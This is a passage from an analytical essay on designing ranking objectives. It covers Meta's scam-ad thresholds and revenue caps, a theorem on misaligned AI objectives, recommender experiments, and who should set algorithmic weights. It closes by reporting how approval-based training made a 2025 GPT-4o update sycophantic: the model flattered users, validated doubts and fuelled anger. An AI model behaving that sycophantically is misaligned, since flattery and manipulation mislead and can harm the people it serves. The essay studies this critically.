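| Revenue floor of 100 | Revenue 100, harm 25 | Revenue 100, harm 50 | Revenue 100, harm 12.5 |

If a company maximises revenue subject to a limit on harm, it bears the whole loss when scams get worse and keeps the whole gain when they get milder. Those losses and gains fall on users instead if the company minimises harm subject to a revenue target. The second objective therefore makes users carry the risk, although it sounds more public-spirited than maximising revenue.

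The weighted sum responds to both changes, sometimes in a way people would find hard to accept. When banks make each scam less harmful, the weighted sum allows so many more ads that total harm doubles. If £1 of harm counts for £2 of revenue, this is the best outcome, and the weighted sum does better than the other designs in both new situations. But people disagree about the weight, and the company's extra revenue doesn't help people who lose their savings to scams.

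Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose one feed scores 10 for revenue and 0 for public value, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. No pair of weights will choose the third feed, because one of the other two always has a higher total. A platform that maximises revenue subject to a minimum public value of 4 would choose the third feed.

### Meta's rules for suspected scam ads

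Meta seems to have used versions of all three designs at once to deal with advertisers it suspected of fraud. The evidence comes from internal documents that Reuters obtained and began reporting on in November 2025, in articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Before each ad auction, Meta's software estimated the chance that an advertiser was committing fraud. Three rules then applied:

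- Meta banned an advertiser only if the software was at least 95% certain of fraud.
- Likely scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win an auction. Meta called this surcharge a "penalty bid".
- In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Reuters puts this at about $135 million out of $90 billion.

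The ban works as a limit, the penalty as a weighted term, and the cap on lost revenue as a revenue floor.

According to the documents, Meta estimated in December 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and it earned about $7 billion a year from such ads. It projected that scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) reports that a Meta security manager later said real scams "might" have accounted for 3–4% of revenue, which would be $5 billion to $7 billion.

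#### What 95% certainty implies

A threshold for banning people implies a view about which mistake is worse. Let p be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster. Banning the advertiser risks harming an honest business, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a wrongful ban. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × the cost of letting a fraudster run. To minimise expected cost, the platform should ban when:

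p > cost of a wrongful ban / (cost of a wrongful ban + cost of letting a fraudster run)

This threshold equals 0.95 only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser counts 19 times as much as letting a fraudster continue. If 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudsters, banning them all would stop about 90 fraudsters and hurt about 10 honest businesses. With a ratio of 19 to 1, those 10 wrongful bans count as much as letting 190 fraudsters continue, so all 100 advertisers stay.

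Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that Meta derived its threshold this way, and the penalty bids weaken the conclusion. If a penalty prevents half the harm a fraudster would do, and costs an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban, the 95% threshold implies that a wrongful ban does about 11 times as much harm as a fraudster. That is still a lot for a mistake that an appeal can often correct. Without the penalty option, if a wrongful ban costs an honest business $2,000 and a typical fraudster takes $10,000 from users, the threshold for a ban should be about 17%.

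A platform can also reduce the cost of wrongly suspending an honest business by suspending suspects only until they prove who they are. If the delay costs an honest business $100, the threshold in this example falls to 1%. Meta was reluctant to verify all advertisers. According to Reuters, it estimated that doing so would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. It has since expanded verification, and Meta (2026) says it wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%.

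#### What a penalty bid does

A higher price can deter a scammer, but it can also give the platform a larger share of the scam's proceeds. Suppose a suspected scammer bids $8 for a slot in a second-price auction, and two honest advertisers bid $5 and $3. The platform subtracts a penalty from the suspect's bid before comparing it with the others.

| Treatment of the suspect | Winner | Price paid |
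| --- | --- | --- |
| No action | Suspect | $5 |
| Penalty of $2 | Suspect | $7 |
| Penalty of $4 | Honest advertiser | $4 |
| Ban | Honest advertiser | $3 |

The small penalty earns the platform the most money and protects nobody. The large penalty keeps the scam off the page, but the honest winner pays $1 more than it would after a ban, because the suspect's bid still sets the price. The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) similarly alleges that competition from scammers drives up prices for legitimate advertisers and pushes their ads off the page. Penalties also remove the least lucrative scams first, so the scammers who can still afford to win are those who take the most from each click.

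Stone said the purpose was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, Meta's penalties worked, on average, more like the $4 penalty than the $2 one. But scammers may still have paid the surcharge and won in many auctions.

#### What a cap on lost revenue does

How tight the 0.15% cap was depends on what counted as lost revenue. Every six months, Meta earned $3.5 billion from just the scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. If every blocked dollar counted, the cap of $135 million would have covered less than 4% of that. But another advertiser can buy the slot a blocked ad leaves. If the replacement paid 90% of the price and the cap counted only the difference, the team could have removed ads worth $1.35 billion. Honest ads blocked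 by mistake also counted towards the cap, which left less room for removing scams.

Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give this some support, since the company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a much larger change than 0.15%. But the manager in charge wrote to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and staff seem to have treated revenue as a limit. In May 2025 they found that 800 accounts sold through Chinese agencies had brought in $28 million from prohibited ads in a month. Asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind many of these accounts, one employee said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million. Meta said that these numbers were not final and that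 it removed many dozens of accounts.

Even a soft cap like this puts the risk on users, as the revenue floor did in the earlier table. If scams become twice as harmful, the team can still give up only the same amount of revenue. The cap's shadow price would show how much this matters. Suppose the last dollar of revenue the team gave up saved users $5. If the team stopped there, the company would be valuing a dollar lost by a user at no more than 20 cents. A harm limit would put the risk on the company instead, because the team would have to keep removing ads until scams fell to the permitted level, however much revenue that lost.

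But a limit protects only what it covers. Taiwan made platforms verify all advertisers and, according to Meta staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta complied. In its own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in markets that required it, and Taiwan's government reported that investment scam ads fell by 96% over a year in which it took other measures too. But many of the same advertisers were targeting other countries, and Meta's system showed their ads more often there. A Meta document from March 2025 noted that the revenue was "rerouted" to the remaining countries and that this "would go for harm as well."

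### When an objective leaves something out

The Taiwanese case is an example of a general problem, in which an algorithm improves what it measures at the expense of what it doesn't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several things, but the algorithm's objective includes only some of them, and the algorithm keeps improving its objective for as long as it can. They prove that, under certain conditions, the algorithm eventually reduces people's welfare below any given level, even if people want everything the objective includes.

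Suppose a feed's algorithm divides 100 units of users' attention between entertainment (x) and everything else they need (y), and it maximises only x. The value to users is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of x or y is worth less than the one before.

| x | y | Value to users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

Value falls without limit as y approaches zero. But if the platform starts with x at 20, the first 30 units of increase in x help users, so early tests of the algorithm would look good even to someone who could measure value directly. The harm begins later, as the algorithm keeps increasing x.

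The theorem has three main conditions:

- Resources are limited, so that beyond some point the algorithm can increase one quantity only by reducing another.
- Going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for people. In mathematical terms, for every level of value u, the set of achievable states worth at least u is closed and bounded. Diminishing returns, as in the example, are a typical reason.
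- At least one omitted quantity can fall far enough to do serious damage.

The last condition matters a lot. If value were √x + √y, an even split would give 14.1 and putting everything into x would still give 10, which is a real loss but not a catastrophe. On a real platform, users can also leave before things get that bad, and engineers change the objective when they notice a problem. The theorem is best read as a warning about objectives that run unchanged for a long time and omit something people can't do without.

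Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a recommender system with four goals: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when each goal is at 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, the algorithm pushes these towards 7.1 each and the other two towards zero, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, total value rose at first and then fell below its starting point, whichever two goals the objective included.

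Adding the missing quantity with a small weight does not always help. In the 100-unit example, an algorithm that maximises x + 0.5y still gives everything to x, because a unit of x always adds more to the total than a unit of y. The usual value model is a weighted sum of this kind. An algorithm that maximises ln x + 0.1 ln y leaves y at about 9 and users with a value of 6.7, even though the weight on y is a tenth of what it should be. This works because each unit of y counts for more as y becomes scarce. A simple limit also keeps y from falling to zero. Maximising x while keeping y at 20 or more gives users a value of 7.4.

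#### Two remedies

One remedy is to hold everything outside the objective constant, so that any gain in the objective is a gain for people. If x is 20, y is 50 and 30 units are unused, the algorithm can raise x to 50, and value rises from 6.9 to 7.8. But if x is 20 and y is 80, no units are unused and the algorithm cannot raise x, even though moving some attention from y to x would increase value. The greater difficulty is that nobody can list everything an algorithm might affect.

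The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly. At each review, people include the things that matter most to them at that moment, relative to what they would have to give up to get them. If x is 20 and y is 80, another unit of x is worth four times as much as another unit of y, so the algorithm should maximise x. Once x reaches 50, another unit of either is worth the same, and the algorithm should stop maximising x.

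This works only if reviews keep pace with the algorithm. If the next review comes after x has reached 90, value has already fallen to 6.8, below the initial 7.4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also have to assume that the algorithm is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted quantities only when this improves its objective. Without that assumption, only switching the algorithm off at once is guaranteed to avoid a loss. They prove that the process reaches the best possible outcome when both remedies are used together, under some further assumptions. People must then know at each review what they value most and least at the margin, which is much more than any platform knows about its users.

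### The sleep-reminder experiment

A safeguard designed to reduce use can serve an engagement objective. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyse an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended after a user received one reminder.

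Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the bonus, and total use rose by 2.18%. These are averages over the whole group, but only 18% of its members received a reminder, compared with 2% of other users. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received a reminder because of the bonus.

The effect also outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, when the researchers stopped tracking it.

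Luo and colleagues think the platform's recommender learned about users' tastes from the reminders. A recommender that underestimates a user's interest in celebrities will rarely show them celebrity videos, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign forced it to show them one, which the researchers call forced exploration. When some users watched, the system updated its estimate of their tastes and chose more engaging videos for them from then on.

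Several findings support this explanation:

- The mix of videos in people's feeds changed and stayed changed. Games, for example, gained about 4% in share, while books lost about 2%.
- Categories that fans of celebrity videos already tended to see gained the most.
- Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, did not change.
- People who never opened the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. did not use it more.

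People became somewhat more likely to watch almost everything the feed offered them, which suggests that the system had become better at choosing videos. If the reminders had simply worked as advertisements for celebrities, people should have become especially likely to watch related videos.

The explanation is an inference, because the researchers could not look inside the recommender. It is surprising that one video among roughly 400 a day could have such a large effect, and that celebrity videos themselves gained less share than games did. The researchers also expected the largest changes among people whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. The study measured use rather than welfare, so some people may simply have found more videos they liked.

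If the learning explanation is right, the platform's mistake was to add a message about well-being while its ranking still maximised engagement, so the system used people's responses to the reminder to learn how to keep them watching. A platform could try leaving such responses out of the training data, or it could limit late-night use directly, for example by ending the feed at an hour the user has chosen. Either way, it would need a holdout experiment to check whether the safeguard still worked months later.

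### How creators, sellers and platforms adapt to a score

People outside the company also learn from a ranking. Suppose a platform wants to promote useful videos and finds that they tend to have chapter headings. Of 100 useful videos, 80 have headings, while only 20 of 100 useless ones do. A video with headings is useful 80% of the time, so the platform gives such videos a bonus. Adding headings takes a minute, and the makers of 60 of the useless videos without headings soon add them. Now only half of the videos with headings are useful, the same share as among all the videos, so headings no longer help the platform identify useful ones.

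A score stays useful longer when the easiest way to raise it is to do what the platform wants. A seller can add keywords to a listing in seconds, but to lower its return rate it usually has to send better products or describe them more honestly. It could also refuse legitimate returns, so the platform would have to check complaints too.

Fraudsters adapt faster than most, because they lose little when a platform catches them. Reuters reports that Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta hired to study its Chinese advertising business, found software that makes fraudulent ads look innocent and an industry of specialists who exploit weaknesses in Meta's enforcement. Meta gave accounts run by its large Chinese agencies extra protection from mistaken removal by leaving their suspicious ads online until a person had reviewed them. Other firms then rented out access to these accounts. A Reuters reporter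 got access to several for $30 or less each and used them to run ads that suggested a return of 10% a week.

New identities are also easy to create. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that a banned advertiser can return as soon as it supplies "a new email address or phone number". Verification would help by making it harder to start again, whereas a more accurate fraud detector would not solve this problem.

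Precise rules also show people how to get around them. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its written policies. The rest, which included fake concert tickets and offers of 80% off a designer brand, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Vaguer rules would catch more of these scams, but honest advertisers would find it harder to know what Meta allows.

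A platform can also adapt to a regulator's score. According to Reuters, Meta noticed that Japanese officials judged its progress by searching its public Ad Library for scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people used to find such ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams they found. Within a few months they were finding none for days at a time, and Meta extended the method to other countries. Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library.

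That is true, and each deletion did some good. But if there are 10,000 scam ads and the officials' searches would find 500 of them, deleting those 500 reduces the real problem by 5% and the measured problem by 100%.

### Designing limits that last

These cases support using limits and weights together. Limits suit harms that no amount of revenue should excuse, while a weight gives the platform a reason to keep reducing harm below the limit. A platform with a £25 million limit on harm and no weight would gain nothing by reducing harm to £20 million, even if doing so cost almost nothing.

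The limit should apply to the harm and should not restrict the team that reduces it. The limit usually cannot be zero. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta argued in court that it never promised the "impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content. A workable limit would be a rate, such as one scam per 1,000 ad views, measured across every country where the platform operates so that the platform could not meet it by moving scams between countries.

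A limit on harm also has to apply to the total increase rather than to each change. A company that allows each product change to raise harm by up to 0.1% could make 50 such changes in a year and raise harm by 5% without breaking its rule.

Someone other than the product team should check whether the platform stays within the limit, using a measure that the algorithm does not optimise and the company cannot predict. Auditors could draw ad views at random instead of searching for known keywords. If one view in 1,000 showed a scam, a sample of 100,000 views would contain about 100 scams, give or take 20, which is precise enough to show whether a platform is far over the limit. Banks' records of where fraud victims first saw the offer would be a separate check.

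Companies' own figures are a poor substitute. Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, but that number can rise because enforcement has improved or because there are more scams. Meta also said in 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. This is better evidence, though people may also stop reporting scams if they think nobody reads the reports. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' messages, according to the documents Reuters saw.

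Limits can apply to intermediaries too. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity work, suggests measuring how often each advertising agency's clients break the rules and dropping agencies whose rate stays above a threshold (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). This would give agencies a reason to vet their clients, and it is harder to evade than a ban on one account because an agency has more to lose than a fraudster using a rented account. The platform would still need to check new agencies, since a dropped one could reopen under another name.

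Finally, the limits and weights need review at fixed dates, and sooner if a separate measure gets worse while the objective improves. A review that changes nothing is of little use. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, says that the risk of scam ads remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram. Meta rejects this preliminary finding, the Associated Press reports. To give a review consequences, a platform can decide in advance what it will do if harm exceeds the limit. It might, for instance, lower its threshold for suspending advertisers from 95% to 80% until the next audit shows that the rate has fallen.

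## Who decides what the algorithm should value

At most platforms, the company chooses the weights and limits in the algorithm's objective. Individual users, the groups that the algorithm affects, a representative panel or a public body could choose them instead. Each would need a way to turn people's judgements into numbers that software can use.

### Users who set their own weights

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that re-ranks a person's X feed according to values the person picks from a library of 78. The researchers started with 145 values from six academic sources, including classic psychological surveys and a study of Reddit communities. They dropped those that a single post cannot express, such as diversity of content, which left 111. They then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts.

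Users can give each value a weight from −1 to 1. A language model rates how strongly a post expresses the value, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (strongly), and the extension calculates:

Score = sum of (user's weight × strength of the value in the post)

A formula that adds up weighted ratings can produce rankings the user did not intend. Suppose a user cares most about humour and gives it a weight of 1, then adds wisdom, usefulness, helpfulness and knowledge at 0.3 each. A joke that rates 2 for humour and 0 for the rest gets a score of 2. A practical guide that rates 2 on each of the other four values gets 2.4 and ranks first. Merging similar values reduces this double counting but does not eliminate it.

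In interviews, ten of 12 people preferred the full library to a shorter list from one of the six sources. The researchers then randomly gave 257 people either the full library or one of the shorter lists. People with the full library used about half of its values within ten minutes, and 32% used even the least popular one. This suggests that a short list would leave out values many people want.

The choice of list also affected the weights. People gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50 when it was on their short list, but 0.07 when they had the full library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that more specific values, such as tolerance and compassion, took its place. Whoever writes the list therefore influences the result, even if users set every weight themselves.

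The extension could reorder only about 70 posts at a time, all of which X had already selected. The language model agreed with human raters 81% of the time on whether a post expressed a value. The tests were also too short to show whether people would keep their settings or go back to X's ranking.

### Feeds built by third parties

People who don't want to adjust dozens of weights can let someone else do it. On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed with its own ranking rule and offer it to other users, who choose which feeds to use. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, explains how this works. When a user opens a feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's own software, which returns a ranked list of posts.

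Most of these feeds have very few followers. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) analysed 88,302 of them, using likes to estimate subscriptions because Bluesky does not reveal who has pinned a feed. About 44% had no likes. Among the rest, the median was three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The feeds had 1.3 million likes in total, so at most 4% of the 33 million accounts in the data had liked one. An earlier analysis, *Bluesky* (2024), found that about 139,000 of 5 million users (2.8%) had done so. Some people use feeds without liking them, so actual use may be higher.

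Most users of other platforms have also stayed with the default. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, fewer than 2% of users opted out, although VentureBeat's *Twitter says its enhanced timeline is working* points out that some may not have known they could. By 2023 the chronological feed had its own tab, and 24% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using it before the experiment began. These participants were active users from a survey panel, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a visible alternative probably leads more people to switch.

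*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that people's neglect of existing controls, such as "See fewer posts like this", is weak evidence of how they would respond to more ambitious options such as third-party feeds. That is a fair point, but the Bluesky figures suggest that people neglect these feeds too.

Third-party feeds also depend on unpaid work. The creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed had less data than Bluesky on how people used their feeds, and most relied on simple keyword rules. Some still built feeds around values that ranking by engagement would miss. One feed promotes posts by people with few followers, and another lets any reader add a post by replying to it with a keyword.

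### Users who act together

Users can also influence a ranking without using any settings, because many recommenders predict what one person will like from the behaviour of others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to change what other people saw.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that such efforts can work under certain conditions. In their model, the recommender has limited data and keeps only the strongest patterns in people's ratings, so it can miss a minority group's tastes altogether and recommend popular items to its members instead.

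Users with mainstream tastes can help a recommender serve readers with niche tastes. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a recommender ignores any author whose ratings total less than 50 points. If 40 readers each give a niche author 1 point, the recommender still shows them bestsellers. If 20 fans of bestsellers each add half a point, the total reaches 50 and the 40 readers start to see the author's books. But if the fans rate the author too highly, the recommender may misclassify them as niche readers and give them worse recommendations.

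The researchers simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record and review books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on data in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers had also added books by ten niche authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, with little effect on overall accuracy. But it would be hard to recruit 80% of mainstream readers for a real campaign.

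A coordinated rating campaign may feel like a protest, but the extra ratings also count as engagement, so they benefit a platform that maximises engagement. Bots and groups that coordinate bad reviews can use the same methods. Collective action therefore gives influence to whoever organises best, which may not be the group with the strongest claim.

### Designing with the people affected

Co-design gives affected groups a formal role. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) argues that users, creators and others should help define a recommender's goals and judge its results. It distinguishes four levels of engagement. In consultation, the lowest level, designers ask people for their opinions. Involvement gives people more substantial input, and participation lets them guide the design. In co-production, the highest level, they have an equal say in the goals and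 outcomes, including whether to launch the system.

One documented procedure for defining fairness begins with interviews. Smith and colleagues asked employees of Kiva, a site where people fund small loans, how questions of fairness arose in their work, and heard many different ideas. Designers can then turn such ideas into mathematical definitions and take them to focus groups. Smith and colleagues later held such focus groups with people whose posts or profiles appear on social media and dating sites. Participants discussed the designers' measures and proposed their own.

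The choice of definition can make a large difference. Suppose a loan site has 1,200 page views to divide between two borrowers. Eight of every 100 people who see the first borrower's page lend money, compared with four for the second.

| Objective | Views for each borrower | Lenders for each borrower | Total lenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most loans | 1,200 and 0 | 96 and 0 | 96 |
| Equal views | 600 and 600 | 48 and 24 | 72 |
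| Equal numbers of lenders | 400 and 800 | 32 and 32 | 64 |

A borrower who asks for "a fair chance" could mean either of the last two rows. An engineer who guesses wrong would build the wrong system, so the second round of discussion matters. Borrowers also cannot tell from a single page how the site divides its views, so they depend on the company for data.

The Kiva study was based on interviews with employees but not with lenders or borrowers, so it was closer to consultation than to co-production. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to develop methods that let non-experts evaluate a recommender. They expect co-design to start with small systems, because a handful of participants cannot represent a platform's users worldwide.

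### Representative panels

A panel of randomly selected people can represent a larger population. In November 2025, Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* brought together a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States. Meta organised it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and companies including Microsoft, PayPal and DoorDash. The forum focused on how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them.

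The Stanford lab usually surveys people, gives them balanced information, lets them discuss it in small groups and with experts, and then surveys them again. Because people have had a chance to think, the second survey is closer to their considered preferences than an ordinary poll. But the panel only advised the companies, and it is unclear what the companies changed as a result.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that was less deliberative but had a clearer influence. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. People mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on and changed parts of the document in response.

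Broad questions also produce answers that are hard to convert into numerical weights. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that participants in two earlier forums were open to many uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed.

A panel could help set the algorithm's values by answering a narrow question. Suppose a platform asks five panel members how many satisfying posts they would give up to avoid one hostile post, and they answer 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10. If each member prefers numbers closer to their own, the median, 2, would win a majority vote against any other number, because three members prefer it to anything higher and three prefer it to anything lower. Using the median also discourages exaggeration. If the last member says 100 instead of 10, the median stays at 2, while the average rises from 3.4 to 21.4.

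### When majority votes go in circles

Votes on more than one issue can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three people rank three feeds. One feed puts friends first, another puts local news first, and the third demotes hostile posts.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | Friends | News | Calm |
| Ben | News | Calm | Friends |
| Cara | Calm | Friends | News |

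Anna and Cara prefer the friends feed to the news feed, Anna and Ben prefer the news feed to the calm feed, and Ben and Cara prefer the calm feed to the friends feed. Each feed therefore loses to another by two votes to one.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a daily ballot on temporary feed priorities, such as boosting local news. Suppose three people vote, and majorities of them prefer a news feed to a calm feed, the calm feed to a friends feed, and the friends feed to the news feed. If each ballot set the current feed against the one that could beat it, their feed would change every day. If they held a single knockout instead, whoever set the order of votes could choose the winner. For example, the friends feed would win if news faced calm first, but the calm feed would win if friends faced news first.

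The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings, including majority voting, can always produce a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

A value model that uses a weighted sum ranks posts consistently, because it gives each post a single number. The difficulty comes earlier, when people have to agree on the weights. Even then, the choice is not always arbitrary. In many groups, majority preferences don't form a cycle, and when there is only one weight to set, the median of people's preferred values works well.

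Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. If Anna has little preference between friends and news while Cara finds hostile posts unbearable, scores out of ten could show that calm is the best compromise. But people can exaggerate their scores, and two people who feel equally strongly may give different ones.

Voting on each weight separately avoids the cycle but can produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose each of the three wants a weight of 3 on a different feature and 0 on the other two. The median weight for every feature is then 0, so the vote removes all three and leaves a feed ranked by engagement alone. A panel should therefore compare complete feeds as well as individual weights, and publish the voting method before anyone votes.

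### A public broadcaster's mandate

An elected government can set broad goals and leave an independent institution to pursue them. The BBC's Royal Charter, for example, requires impartial, high-quality and distinctive output that informs, educates and entertains. It does not specify how many documentaries should appear on the home page of the BBC's streaming service, so the BBC still has to translate these requirements into a ranking of programmes.

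*Transparently Serving the Public*, a 2023 conference paper by Andreas Grün and Xenija Neufeld, describes how the German public broadcaster ZDF measures public-service values in its recommendations and explains its metrics and algorithms to viewers. ZDF also corrected biases in its recommendations and added some exploration to collect data on little-seen programmes.

Diversity is one value that a broadcaster can measure fairly easily, for example as the chance that two programmes picked at random from a list belong to different genres. A list of eight crime dramas, one documentary and one news programme scores 38%. A list of five dramas, three documentaries and two news programmes scores 69%. To use diversity as a guardrail, a broadcaster could choose the list with the highest predicted viewing among those that score at least 60%.

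A public broadcaster that measures only the range of genres it recommends can miss that viewers scroll past the documentaries, so it should also measure the diversity of what people watch. A list of recommendations can also cover five genres and still show only life in the capital. The broadcaster's mandate calls for public value, but its staff decide whether that means a variety of genres, regions or political viewpoints. If they publish these decisions, viewers and politicians can at least challenge them.

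### The charge of paternalism

Critics often object that ranking by anything other than users' own behaviour is paternalistic, because it replaces people's choices with someone else's idea of what is good for them. Ekstrand and colleagues raise a similar concern about well-meaning designers who do not share the values of the people they want to help.

A common argument is that every default already contains a value judgement. In August 2026, X's code weighted a reply ten times as heavily as a like, a ratio that somebody chose. The choice of what to predict matters too. Epstein and colleagues found that X's default feed tended to promote posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules, and to demote posts expressing care for others or for nature. There is no evidence that X intended this effect.

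A platform cannot avoid making value judgements, but that does not justify any particular one. Whether a default is paternalistic depends largely on whom it protects and how easily people can opt out. Demoting gossip because it wastes the reader's time is paternalistic, but demoting posts that stir up hatred of a minority is not mainly paternalistic, because the purpose is to protect other people. Users should be able to switch off the first rule, but it is less clear that they should be able to switch off the second.

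Bluesky takes this approach to defaults. Its *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* describes a standard feed that users can remove or replace. Opting out of a feed is useful only if the choice persists. After a court ruled against a setting that did not persist, Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram have been able to keep a feed without profiling since January 2026, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026).

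A platform could also choose its default feed by asking a random group of new users to pick one, with no option preselected and the options in random order. If 70% picked the calm feed, that would be a better reason to make it the default than few people leaving the current feed is to keep it.

Letting users choose what the algorithm values can also harm society. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people may use value settings to see only posts that fit their ideology. Someone who enjoys contempt for the other party could give it a positive weight. Individual settings are therefore best suited to choices that mainly affect the user, while choices that could harm others should be made collectively in some form.

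### Government control over speech

A collective decision may involve the state, in which case the danger is censorship rather than paternalism. Setting a broadcaster's mandate lets a government influence which programmes are recommended, while setting the weights of a social media feed lets it influence which citizens other people can hear. It could define "hostility" to include harsh criticism of ministers, and those posts would rank lower without being deleted, probably without anyone noticing.

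Governments can still suppress speech when companies set the weights. Zhou and colleagues cite the argument that this is easier when a few platforms control what everyone sees, because governments have only a few companies to pressure. Third-party feeds would spread that control, but only if they do not all depend on the same supplier. In 2024 a single tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of Bluesky's custom feeds. Platform owners can also abuse their control, as happened when X favored Musk's posts.

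The state can act without choosing which opinions are promoted or demoted. It can require platforms to disclose their weights, offer alternative feeds and let independent auditors test for harm. If a law requires a platform to reduce something like hostility, a body independent of ministers should define it, and courts should be able to review the definition. Auditors could also test the scoring model by swapping the names in a post. "The prime minister is a corrupt liar" should lose as many points as the same sentence about the leader of the opposition.

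## Objectives for AI assistants that advise and buy

An AI assistant asked for a desk lamp may recommend just one and give reasons, while a search page would show a dozen. Some assistants can also place the order. According to the references in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, for buying inside ChatGPT, in September 2025, and its competitor Perplexity offered Instant Buy by March 2026.

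Algorithmic attention rents could be measured on Amazon by comparison with the organic ranking. When an assistant gives a single answer, there is no organic ranking to compare it with. Payment can also influence how the assistant words its answer. Suppose two lamps suit the buyer equally well. An assistant could call one "well reviewed" and say of the other that "some buyers mention a loose switch". Both statements might be true, but most people would buy the first lamp.

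Assistants also differ from feeds because training on users' approval changes what they write, whereas a feed's algorithm chooses among posts that other people wrote.

### How approval enters training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and train it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and training makes the ones that score well on several reward signals more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's Model Spec, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a value model shape a feed.

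On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

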